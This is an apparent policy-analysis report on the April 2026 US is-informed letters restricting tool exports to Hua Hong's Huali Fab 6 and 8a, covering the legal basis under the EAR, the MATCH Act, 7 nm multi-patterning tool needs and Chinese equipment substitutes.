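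The result supports the view that SMIC was still the main producer, but it is only weak evidence that Huali was not making advanced chips. Laboratories can easily buy phones to take apart, but AI processors go to data centres and are harder to obtain, and laboratories cannot examine chips that have not yet reached customers. If Huali did adopt SMIC's process, its chips might also look much like SMIC's. No published teardown has identified a 7 nm chip from Huali, which would be surprising after a year of volume production but not after a few months of samples.

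In September, Huawei brought forward its next Ascend processor, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, as Ma Tong (2026) reported in *China's chip push gains momentum* for the state-run Global Times. The earlier date gives Huawei's foundries more work and makes the reported plan to use Hua Hong more believable, because Huawei is already short of processors and needs more wafers from somewhere. But this is evidence only of motive, since Huawei could also get those wafers from new lines at SMIC or from the smaller chipmakers in southern China with which it has links.

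A new US rule will also lead more Chinese chip designers to want a second domestic supplier, whether or not Huali is ready to be one. Since 19 November, foreign foundries have faced tighter limits on making chips at 16 nm and below for Chinese designers. Before that, a designer could avoid a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging firm confirmed that a chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Zheng explained that designers without prior US clearance for a new chip now have to wait for case-by-case approval or find a production line in mainland China.

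Hua Hong's share price is weak evidence about Fab 6, because the listed company does not own the plant. Its shares jumped 12% after the March Reuters story. They rose again, along with SMIC's, around the day the rule took effect, because investors expected domestic foundries to take over the tape-outs, according to Wei (2026) in *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫*. Six days later, Hua Hong's shares fell 13.89% in a general sell-off.

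### Why outsiders struggle to tell

Freifeld noted that it can be difficult to pinpoint which factories make advanced chips. Several features of the industry explain why.

The same immersion lithography machine can print 28 nm chips or, if the fab exposes the wafer several times for each fine layer, 7 nm chips. The first machine Hua Hong installed at Fab 6 was of this type. A visitor who saw it running could not tell which kind of chip it was printing, and neither could someone looking at a satellite image.

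Chipmakers also have reason to keep quiet, since being known for advanced chips makes a fab a target for export controls. SMIC has sold 7 nm-class chips for years, but an executive-level source told Nikkei Asia that it does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as "advanced". Customers have the same reason to protect a supplier, so Biren's silence about its foundry is uninformative. A teardown can identify a foundry's process but not normally the fab that made the chip, so even a confirmed 7 nm chip from Huali would leave some doubt about Fab 6 and 8a.

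The ownership of fabs can be just as unclear. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI processors would start production by the end of the year and two more in 2026. It was unclear who owned them, and Huawei denied planning fabs of its own, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025). Uncertainty about the contents of one cleanroom is unsurprising when even the location and ownership of whole factories are uncertain.

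### Fab 6

The innocent explanation for Fab 6, that it mainly makes ordinary chips and also does some 7 nm research, is probably mostly true. Huali advertises the plant as a 28/22 nm foundry, and chips at those nodes go into products such as display drivers and wireless devices. The plant was designed to process 40,000 wafers a month, so even if Huali reaches its reported 7 nm target of a few thousand wafers a month, most of the output could still be ordinary chips. Foundries also tend to do their research in their most advanced fab, because the best machines and the most experienced engineers are already there. A plant can make 28 nm chips commercially and research 7 nm without becoming an advanced fab in any useful sense.

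A pure research line would not explain all of the evidence, because it does not need a production target or plans for a large customer to move its orders there. Two people described the target to Reuters in March, and the separate claims about Biren and Huawei both involve commercial products. If the line is only for research, either all of these people are wrong or Huali has abandoned the plan. Nothing published between June and December suggests that it has. DIGITIMES reported that Hua Hong Group signed strategic agreements with four Chinese equipment suppliers in October. That would be consistent with continuing the plan, but the group has so many older fabs that it had plenty of other reasons to sign.

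By December, Fab 6 was therefore most likely between a customer's tape-out and early test production of 7 nm chips. If Huali made the BR20X samples, the fab was at the later end of that range. It is reasonable to expect volume production in 2027 if the yield improves and the plant can get the tools it needs.

### Fab 8a

Most of this evidence is not about 8a. Nobody has reported research, a tape-out, a customer or an equipment supplier there. The 7 nm claims in the March story concern Fab 6 or an unspecified Huali line, and they should not be applied to both sites just because the letters reportedly named both.

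The apparent newness of 8a helps the case that it will make advanced chips a little. If 8a lies outside the listed company, as seems likely, it would probably make logic chips at 28 nm or finer, given how the group divides its work. If Huali wants to make more than a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month, it will eventually need more cleanroom space, and it is easier to plan a new process around an unfinished building than a busy 28 nm plant.

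The same facts also fit an ordinary 28 nm fab. China has large demand for such chips, and a state-owned group could well build a second plant to make them. The building could also be one of the fabs serving Huawei in the Financial Times report, but only the timing connects them. Even if Hua Hong plans to make 7 nm chips there, it could equip the plant for 28 nm if the tools for 7 nm did not arrive.

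The officials who reportedly singled out 8a may know much more than this, for example from equipment orders that specify the process, but people outside the government have only their conclusion. Hua Hong more likely than not intends at least part of 8a for advanced chips. The main evidence is that the department seems to have deliberately included a site that few people had heard of. This inference assumes that the officials had good information, and a single published tender or planning document could overturn it.

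## What the letters forbid and whom they bind

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department needed only to find an "unacceptable risk" that American items would support advanced chip production at Fab 6 or 8a before it sent its letters. It did not have to prove that either fab makes such chips. A company that receives a letter must get a licence before it ships anything the letter covers. For a Chinese customer, this requirement is close to a ban, but it covers fewer companies and machines than an order to "halt" shipments might suggest.

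### How an is-informed letter works

The department has not published the letters, so their legal basis is an inference. The best fit is section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with chip factories. That section, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence to send any item "subject to the EAR" to a particular end user. That phrase covers goods, software and technology of American origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods with American content or technology. The EAR contain similar powers for other cases, such as military users, and the department may have cited more than one of them.

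Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. BIS can give it orally but must follow with a signed letter within two working days. The customer gets no hearing, and section 744.23 sets no expiry date.

The recipient must then hold its covered shipments. The licence requirement can apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from a third country and transfers inside China, so even a spare part already in a Shanghai warehouse may need a licence before it can move. The company applies through BIS's online system, describing the item, its value, the parties and the intended use. BIS normally consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before it decides.

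For a Chinese-owned fab, officials start from a presumption of denial. They review an application case by case only if a foreign-made item outside the section's licence requirements performs the same function. Lam could argue, for example, that Hua Hong would buy a Japanese or Chinese etching machine instead. Officials might reject that argument, and the letters could set a stricter standard, but an American supplier has a stronger case for a licence when its tool is easier to replace.

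Violations can lead to large fines. BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for shipping ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into a wafer, through its Korean unit to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the maximum the law allows.

The wording of section 744.23 may also explain why Freifeld described the target both as two facilities and as Huali. The section's general rule applies to facilities, but its provision for letters applies to end users. A letter could therefore name a Huali company as the customer and give Fab 6 and 8a as the locations.

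### The rule that already existed

US law already restricted supplies to Chinese fabs that make "advanced-node" chips. Under section 772.1 of the EAR, a logic chip is advanced-node if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or uses a non-planar transistor architecture such as the FinFET. The law firm briefing *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, from ArentFox Schiff, gives the same test in describing a related rule on finished AI chips.

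Huali's reported 7 nm process falls well within this definition, and the 14 nm process that Hua Hong originally planned for Fab 6 would too. The 28/22 nm chips Huali advertises fall outside it, assuming they use flat transistors.

What a supplier needed a licence for, before any letter arrived, depended on what it knew about the plant:

| What the supplier knew about the fab | What needed a licence under section 744.23 |
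|---|---|
| It makes advanced-node chips | Any item subject to the EAR that will be used to develop or make chips there, including ordinary spare parts |
| It makes chips, but perhaps not advanced-node ones | Chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the US control list |
| It makes only older chips | Nothing, although other rules restrict the most advanced tools for almost any Chinese plant |

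Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely true, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts.

### What the letters added

The letters removed doubt about Fab 6, which its owner lists as a 28/22 nm fab. Even before the letters, a toolmaker that was unsure whether the plant made advanced chips needed a licence to ship it most purpose-built chipmaking machines. It could ship them without a licence only if it was confident that the plant made no advanced chips at all.

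Huali's website and written assurances from the customer could have supported that confidence until March 2026, when the Reuters report on 7 nm work made it much harder to defend. Toolmakers also send engineers into fabs to install and tune machines, so they often know more about a customer's plans than its website shows. Some suppliers may have stopped shipping or applied for licences on their own, while others continued to ship. The letters replaced the recipients' own judgment with the same requirement for all of them.

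The letters also dealt with uncertainty over when the general rule starts to apply. The rule covers a facility where "production" of advanced-node chips occurs, but the EAR treat prototypes and pilot production as "development", which they define as everything before serial production. Fab 6 was probably at the tape-out stage when the letters went out. A supplier could have known all about the 7 nm project and still argued that advanced production had not begun, though BIS might have disagreed, particularly if the fab was making samples for a paying customer.

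The gap is wider for 8a. If the plant is still under construction, it produces no chips, so a literal reading of the general rule leaves it out. BIS could reply that knowledge under the EAR extends to probable future events. A letter avoids this dispute because BIS can send one on the basis of risk. It can block tools before the plant opens, when a restriction is most effective because a fab buys most of its machines before opening.

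A letter can also cover a whole plant. Most of Fab 6's output is probably still ordinary 28/22 nm chips, and tools for those lines would need licences too if the letters cover the entire site, as Freifeld's account implies. The department has a practical reason to cover the whole site, because many tools work on both ordinary and advanced lines and a fab can move them between the two. But the measure then probably affects more of Hua Hong's ordinary business than of its AI chip production, at least for now.

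### Letters, rules and the Entity List

The department could have restricted exports to Hua Hong by other means. The best known is the Entity List, a published list of companies and organisations that exporters cannot supply without a licence. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, on one day in December 2024 BIS added 140 names to the list and tightened the chip-equipment rules.

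| | Is-informed letter | General rule on advanced fabs | Entity List entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The companies that receive it | Everyone who handles items subject to the EAR | Everyone who handles items subject to the EAR |
| What triggers the licence requirement | A shipment to the named customer | What the supplier knows about the fab | The listed company's part in the deal |
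| Is it public? | Not unless someone discloses it | Yes | Yes |
| How officials can undo it | With another letter | By amending the regulation | By a vote of several departments and a published notice |

A letter saves time mostly in drafting and in getting other departments to agree, since BIS can also bring a published rule into force before taking comments. The larger difference is that a letter is not made public when it is sent. China would have found it harder to ignore a public blacklisting of its second-largest chipmaker a few weeks before President Trump's visit to Beijing, which may be one reason the department chose letters.

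In 2022, the department sent letters first and soon followed them with general rules. That summer it wrote to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA to restrict shipments to advanced fabs in China, and in late August it told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips there without a licence. In October, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied similar restrictions to all exporters. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) then revised the chip-factory rule into roughly its present form. The department repeated the pattern in November 2024, when it ordered TSMC by letter to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 it issued the general rule for foundries that ArentFox Schiff described.

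The Trump administration has used letters fairly often, according to Freifeld, but their restrictions have not always become regulations, and some did not last. In May 2025 the department sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens restricting sales of chip-design software to China, and it withdrew them within about six weeks as part of a trade truce with Beijing. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and by August it was granting those licences.

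The 2022 precedent is a poor guide to what will happen with Hua Hong. The letters sent to toolmakers that year made up for the lack of a general rule on advanced Chinese fabs. The April 2026 letters apply an existing rule to two plants, so there is less to turn into a regulation. The natural next step would be to add the Huali companies to the Entity List.

### What has changed since April

As of 8 December 2026, there was no public sign of an Entity List entry for Hua Hong or Huali, or of a rule that names Fab 6 or 8a. According to FDD, the Pentagon reportedly considered adding Hua Hong to its list of Chinese military companies in November 2025. That list mainly affects business with the US military and would not by itself stop a toolmaker from shipping to Shanghai.

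It is much harder to tell whether the department has eased the restrictions. US law keeps licence applications and decisions confidential, and BIS can change or withdraw a letter as quietly as it sent it. Lam could have received a licence for Fab 6 in September without any outsider learning of it, unless the sale was large enough to disclose to investors. The lack of news is therefore weak evidence about licences. It is good evidence that the department has not made an Entity List entry, which would have appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

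Two later moves by the department in 2026 do not restrict tools for these fabs, though they can look like follow-ups. The June guidance on "loopholes", which drew a protest from China's commerce ministry, concerned sales of AI chips to the overseas units of Chinese companies. Lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). A November rule aimed to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP. If these measures affect Hua Hong at all, it is by giving Chinese companies more reason to buy processors made at home.

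### McGuire's objection

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the White House National Security Council under President Biden, told Freifeld that the letters were "an overdue and welcome first step" from the Trump administration. But he said that to have any effect, the measure "must capture all shipments from U.S. toolmakers, including from their overseas subsidiaries".

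He is concerned that American toolmakers do much of their manufacturing abroad. Lam has a large factory in Malaysia, and both Applied Materials and KLA build machines in Singapore. American goods remain subject to US law when shipped through another country, as Applied Materials found with its shipments through Korea. A machine built in Malaysia, by contrast, comes under the EAR only if it contains enough controlled American content, generally more than 25% of its value for sales to China, or if it falls under a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule extends US law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

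BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced two foreign direct product rules for chip equipment in December 2024. One covers specified advanced tools sent anywhere in China. The other covers a much wider range of equipment but applies only to companies with a "Footnote 5" designation on the Entity List. Hua Hong is apparently not on the list, so the second rule does not apply to it. The gap in the controls is therefore widest for less specialised machines from overseas factories. A 28/22 nm fab needs plenty of these machines, and many of them would also be useful for making 7 nm chips.

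"Any effect" is still too strong, because even a letter that covered only items already subject to the EAR would stop shipments from American factories and the supply of American-made parts for machines built elsewhere. It would also stop transfers of American software and technical data, which a toolmaker can hardly avoid when it installs a complex machine. The department may have covered the subsidiaries another way, for instance through its separate power over the activities of "US persons". McGuire did not say that the letters had failed to meet his condition. If they did fail, the companies could keep supplying Hua Hong from Asia with much of what they had sold it before, and the main result would be to move the work to other factories.

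A Footnote 5 entry for the company that owns Fab 6 would deal with most of this problem. It would bind every supplier and cover tools that American companies make in Malaysia and Singapore. It would restrict Japanese and Dutch companies much less, because the December 2024 rules exempt equipment exported from those countries.

### Suppliers that got no letter

American companies that did not receive a letter must still obey the general rule, since Section 744.23 explicitly provides that the absence of a notice does not excuse anyone. The Reuters story has no legal force, but it makes it hard for such a company to claim that it knows Fab 6 makes only older chips, so shipping listed equipment there without a licence would be risky. The company's position on 8a is less clear because, on one reading of the law, the general rule does not apply until the plant is running, and equipping it before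 then would be lawful.

ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan are regulated mainly by their own governments. Since September 2024, the Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's 1980Di, the model Hua Hong installed at Fab 6 in 2018. The Dutch government could refuse a licence for the two fabs, but the American letters do not oblige it to. FDD pointed out that ASML had serviced machines already in China and that Tokyo Electron had sold key inputs to Chinese companies. It urged Washington to press the Dutch and Japanese governments to close these gaps and, if necessary, to extend US law to Dutch and Japanese tools without those governments' agreement.

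Hua Hong could also move machines between its own fabs. If Huali Micro sent an American etcher from Fab 5 to Fab 6, that would be a transfer within China under the EAR, which can need a licence just as an export does. But Hua Hong did not receive the letters, and the US has few ways to inspect the plants or punish the move, short of blacklisting the companies. The Huali companies already rent space and lease equipment to one another, so a transfer would not look unusual.

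### Spare parts and service

Fab 6 has been running for years, so it may depend as much on its existing machines as on new ones. Chipmaking tools constantly need replacement parts, and the toolmakers' engineers keep the machines adjusted. According to Freifeld's sources, the letters cover "tools and other materials", which probably includes parts. If BIS used the full power in section 744.23, even a simple American-made seal or valve for Fab 6 would need a licence.

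An engineer's labour is more complicated, because it is not an "item". A software update or a confidential repair manual is one, but a technician who adjusts a machine with the tools and parts on site may export nothing. Other rules cover some of this work. The EAR prohibit servicing an illegally exported machine, but most of the machines at Fab 6 presumably arrived lawfully. Since October 2022 the rules on US persons have also restricted the support that American companies and citizens can give to advanced production in China. Those rules too depend largely on whether the plant does advanced production, and BIS has exempted many Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries. A foreign subsidiary is not normally a US person. Lam's local Chinese staff might therefore be able to keep some machines at Fab 6 running, at least until one needed a new American part.

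### The MATCH Act

Congress has been working on a bill that could close most of these gaps. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026, about three weeks before the letters went out. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, named Hua Hong directly and covered any facility that the company owns, controls or has ever owned, whatever chips the plant makes. No evidence of 7 nm work would have been needed, and Hua Hong's old 200 mm fabs for power chips would have faced the same policy of denial as Fab 6. Allied countries would have had 150 days to adopt matching controls before the US extended its own to their companies.

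The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's science legislation tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By then Baumgartner had offered a narrower text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which no longer mentioned Hua Hong. It kept special treatment for SMIC and two memory-chip makers, but a Hua Hong plant would qualify only if it was "engaged in the production of advanced-node integrated circuits". Federal agencies would have to decide whether a plant met that test, which again raises the difficulty over pilot production and unfinished buildings.

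The department sent its letters in the same week that the committee took up the version of the bill that omitted Hua Hong. Officials may have used the letters to restrict plants that the bill no longer named, but no public evidence connects the two events.

If the agencies listed Fab 6, the substitute would go much further than the letters. It covered foreign-made tools with any American content, and it required licences for servicing, including remote help, training and adjustments to the manufacturing process. It gave allies 240 days to match the US controls and then directed BIS to send is-informed letters to the heads of toolmakers in allied countries and in China. The agencies also seem to have had little room to leave Fab 6 off the list. To omit a candidate, they would apparently have to certify that the government had no information suggesting that it qualified, which would be awkward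 after the April letters.

The House never voted on H.R. 8170 as a standalone bill. In July lawmakers moved to fold it and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The following week the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was still travelling to Washington to lobby against the measure, and one senator thought it might slip to 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

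Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defence bill released on 8 December includes a version of the MATCH Act, and that the House could vote on the bill within days. McGuire told them that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical advanced tools that suppliers can currently export to China. As he described it, the ban would apply to types of tool, so it would affect Fab 6 and 8a whether or not anyone could show what they make. Even if Congress passes the bill in December, any new controls on allied toolmakers could take months to arrive. If the bill keeps the April text's 240-day deadline and is signed at the end of the year, allies would have until late August 2027, and Hua Hong could use that time to stock up on Dutch and Japanese machines.

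## Which tools a 7 nm line needs and what could replace them

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three American companies that probably received letters, sell equipment for the steps between exposures, which include depositing films, etching them, polishing them flat and checking the result. None of them makes the machines that print circuit patterns. A Chinese 7 nm line needs an unusual amount of equipment for these steps because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Chinese and Japanese companies can supply much of this equipment, so Hua Hong would probably lose months rather than years on most steps. KLA's inspection machines would take longer to replace. The delay is likely to be longer at 8a than at Fab 6.

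### From bare silicon to a finished wafer

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm, but only ASML sells them and the Dutch government has not licensed any for China. Chinese fabs rely on immersion machines, which use 193 nm light. The smallest pitch (the distance from one line to the next) that these can print is

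$$p_{min} = 2k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $NA$, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. With water under the lens it reaches 1.35. The factor $k_1$ reflects how well the fab has tuned its process, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. The limit is therefore about 71 nm. SMIC's newest process has wires 32.5 nm apart, so no amount of tuning would let an immersion machine print them in one exposure. The fab has to build them out of a coarser pattern, and most of the extra work falls to other machines.

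The fab builds the transistors first. It etches the silicon surface into rows of thin upright fins, fills the gaps with oxide, polishes the wafer flat and etches the oxide back until the tops of the fins are exposed. Implanters fire charged atoms into chosen areas to set how the silicon conducts. The fab then lays temporary gates across the fins and grows new crystal on either side of each gate to carry current in and out. Finally, it removes the temporary gates and fills the slots with an insulating film a few atoms thick and several layers of metal. Ordinary deposition would clog such narrow slots, so the fab uses atomic layer deposition, which coats every surface evenly, one layer of atoms at a time.

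The wiring goes on top, usually in ten or more layers. For each layer, the fab deposits an insulator, etches trenches and holes into it, lines them, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. The lowest wires are nearly as fine as the fins and need multi-patterning, while the upper ones are coarse enough for single exposures.

Throughout production, the fab measures line widths, film thicknesses and how well each layer lines up with the one beneath. It also scans wafers for particles and broken patterns. Engineers cannot test a transistor properly until it has some wiring, weeks after they etch its fins. If an etching machine drifts out of specification in the meantime, it can spoil every wafer it processes unless an inspection machine catches the fault.

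### How one layer turns into seventeen operations

Huawei has filed patents on self-aligned quadruple patterning, a method that may let it make advanced chips without EUV, according to Fortune (2026). The method can be used, for example, to make wires 32.5 nm apart.

The immersion machine prints lines at a pitch of 130 nm, well within its range. The fab etches these lines into a sacrificial film and coats them with a thin, even layer of another material. It etches that coating away everywhere except on the side walls of the lines, then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, which halves the pitch to 65 nm. The fab transfers the pattern of the walls into a second sacrificial film and repeats the process, which halves the pitch again to 32.5 nm. It can then etch the pattern into the layer it wants to keep. The resulting stripes are unbroken, so the fab needs further exposures to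 cut them where the circuit requires gaps.

Here is a simplified count, assuming two cuts and leaving out cleaning and measurement:

| Operation | Single exposure | Quadruple patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Film depositions | 1 | 5 |
| Exposures | 1 | 3 |
| Etches and removals | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 3 | 17 |

Exposures triple, but etches increase ninefold. The US and its allies have kept EUV machines out of China, so Chinese fabs need more of the deposition and etching machines that Applied and Lam sell.

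Each operation can also damage the chip. If each one ruins 0.2% of the dies, a layer that needs three operations loses 0.6% of them, and a layer that needs seventeen loses 3.3%. Over ten such layers, the losses are about 6% and 29%.

Besides avoiding stray particles, the fab has to control the thickness of the coating, which sets the position of the final lines. A coating 1 nm too thick narrows every second gap by 2 nm, 1 nm on each side, and the gap may be only 16 nm wide. The fab has to find such errors with measuring machines and correct them in the deposition and etching steps, so it can't treat the three kinds of tool as separate purchases.

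### Who makes the machines

Chinese toolmakers have gained ground quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites figures from China's semiconductor industry association that put domestic equipment at 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The last column below uses the same figures:

| Step | American suppliers among the three | Japanese and European alternatives | Chinese alternatives | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 |
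|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None | ASML, Nikon | SMEE, Aishengna | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| Deposition | Applied, Lam | Tokyo Electron, ASM International, Kokusai Electric | Naura, Piotech | Over 40% |
| Etching | Lam, Applied | Tokyo Electron, Hitachi High-Tech | AMEC, Naura | Over 40% |
| Implantation | Applied | Sumitomo Heavy Industries | Kingstone | No figure |
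| Polishing | Applied | Ebara | Hwatsing | No figure |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied | Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec, ASML | Skyverse, SiCarrier | 25% (measurement) |

These shares cover spending by all Chinese fabs, most of which make older chips. The share of etching steps that Chinese machines could handle on a 7 nm line could be lower than 40%, because 7 nm work is harder, or higher, because a fab with no other supplier will accept a machine it would once have rejected.

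Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching. AMEC has said for years that foreign chipmakers use some of its etchers on lines more advanced than anything in China. In deposition, Naura and Piotech make tools for many ordinary films, but a FinFET line also needs very even atomic-layer coatings and carefully grown crystal, and Applied, ASM International and Tokyo Electron have far more experience with both. Polishing is a smaller problem, since Ebara and Hwatsing both sell capable machines. In implantation, Applied's main rival, Axcelis, is also American, which leaves Hua Hong with Japanese machines or less proven Chinese ones.

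KLA will probably be the hardest of the three to replace. KLA reported that wafer inspection brought in 51% of its revenue in the March quarter, and no Japanese or European company has an equally broad range. Hitachi's electron-beam machines measure line widths very well, but an electron beam is too slow to search whole wafers for rare defects. A fab can run 7 nm wafers with poorer inspection, but it will take longer to find out why they fail, which Huali most needs to know at this stage.

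Huali would need time to fit each replacement machine into its 7 nm process. SMIC used American equipment to make the 7 nm chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, according to Fortune (2024). If Huali started from SMIC's recipe, as it plausibly did, engineers had tuned those settings on American machines. Huali would have to run test wafers on each substitute, adjust the recipe and check that neighbouring steps still worked. This might take a few months for a step with a good alternative, and Huali can work on several steps at once.

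### Fab 6 can borrow, 8a has to buy

Fab 6 already has most of the types of machine a 7 nm line needs. A 28 nm plant uses immersion lithography, implanters, polishers and many etching and deposition tools. To convert part of the fab, Huali needs better atomic-layer deposition tools, etchers that can cut evenly shaped fins, and finer measurement tools. It may have bought some of these years ago for the 14 nm process it once planned.

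A small line would need few immersion lithography machines, or scanners. If each 7 nm wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and a scanner manages 100,000 exposures a month, a line of 3,000 wafers a month needs one and a half scanners and a line of 20,000 needs ten. The assumed 100,000 exposures is less than half of what ASML's current immersion machines could do if they ran without stopping at the 330 wafers an hour reported by Tom's Hardware. Fab 6 could probably free up two scanners by making fewer 28 nm chips, and it could reassign some etching and deposition machines in the same way. The letters alone are therefore unlikely to prevent Huali from reaching its reported target of a few thousand wafers a month.

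Parts and service are a slower problem for Fab 6. Lam Research's customer support business took in nearly $2.5 billion in the June quarter, about 37% of total revenue, according to the transcript of its July earnings call, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That business includes upgrades as well as repairs and spare parts. At KLA, services made up 23% of revenue. Chipmakers would not pay so much if they could easily maintain the machines themselves. A fab that loses this support keeps running at first, but its engineers wait longer between repairs, strip some machines for parts to keep others going, and accept more downtime. This also hurts the 28 nm business.

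If the building at 8a is still unfinished, Hua Hong has few or no machines there to reassign. The fab needs a complete set before it can produce its first wafer, so a single missing type can delay production. Hua Hong could move some machines from the group's other plants, but those plants make older chips and are mostly at full capacity.

On the other hand, 8a is empty and has no working process to preserve, so engineers could design one around Chinese and Japanese machines from the start. China now requires new fab capacity to use at least 50% domestic equipment, according to Tom's Hardware, so Hua Hong was presumably already planning to buy a lot of it. The cutoff probably delays 8a more than it delays Fab 6, but 8a could end up depending less on American suppliers.

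Two earlier cases followed roughly this pattern. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory company, was still preparing its first plant for production when the US blacklisted it in 2018. American engineers left and the project stalled. YMTC, another memory maker, had a working process and an equipped fab when it lost American supplies in 2022. It was delayed but kept producing, and later expanded with more Chinese equipment. The comparison is imperfect because Jinhua also lost the Taiwanese partner that was supplying its technology, and Chinese tools were much weaker in 2018.

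### What a stockpile can cover

Chinese chipmakers have been stockpiling equipment for years. They spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, Tom's Hardware reported. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC reportedly have enough ASML machines to keep expanding for the next few years, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*. Nobody has published a similar account of Hua Hong's stockpile. The group had good reason to build one, particularly after Reuters reported its 7 nm work in March, but the letters came only about five weeks after that story.

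Stockpiles work best for whole machines and for parts that wear out at a known rate, such as seals and the inner linings of etching chambers. A fab can calculate how many of these parts it will use in a year and stock them in advance. Unusual failures are harder to plan for, because a machine contains thousands of parts and the one that breaks may not be in stock.

Stockpiling tools would not give Hua Hong access to the toolmaker's engineers or future software. Hua Hong also can't reliably choose the right tools for a recipe it has not finished. If Huali discovers in 2027 that one of its fin-etching steps needs a different kind of chamber, the chambers it stockpiled in 2026 won't help.

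Chemical supply is a separate weakness. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that captures the pattern, spoils within months, so a fab cannot stockpile several years' supply. Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the type used in immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). The main suppliers are Japanese, and none is known to have received an American letter. Japan could do more damage to the photoresist supply with its own export controls than the US did in April.

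Chinese fabs can also turn to a grey market. Tom's Hardware described them using independent engineers and unofficial parts to keep older ASML machines running. The same methods would work for American etching tools, at higher cost and with less certain results.

### Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier

Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, sells deposition, etching and cleaning equipment. Its revenue reached 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020, and it has orders into 2027. AMEC's revenue and profit each grew by more than 30% in 2025. Piotech also had record sales that year, according to Morales in *US stops exports of tools to China's number two chip maker*.

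Naura is a serious supplier and is growing fast, but it is still much smaller than KLA, and the two companies mostly sell different kinds of machine. KLA's accounts show revenue of about $9.4 billion for the same three quarters, more than twice Naura's. Some coverage exaggerates Naura's success. Tom's Hardware, for example, ranked it ahead of KLA as the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by 2025 sales.

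SiCarrier supported the 7 nm research at Fab 6, and its range matches what Applied, Lam and KLA sell between them. At the SEMICON China trade fair in March 2025 it exhibited around 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing. By September 2025 it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan of orders and a valuation of 65 billion yuan. But exhibiting tools does not prove that they work in production, and most toolmakers take years to perfect a single type. The US put SiCarrier on the Entity List in December 2024, so it also has to build its machines without American parts.

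In March 2026 one of SMIC's founders and the heads of Naura, YMTC and the chip-design software company Empyrean described China's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking for consolidation, and probably for money, so they had some reason to stress its weaknesses.

### The Shanghai scanners

In 2026, the effort to replace lithography tools drew the most attention, although the April letters probably affect those tools least. On 27 July, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion lithography machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT before the end of that year, and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell by more than 8% on the day of the report.

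Potkin (2026) identified the company a day later as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. It has taken in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a newer firm that has been testing a prototype with SMIC's help since September 2025. Potkin's source said the machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's models.

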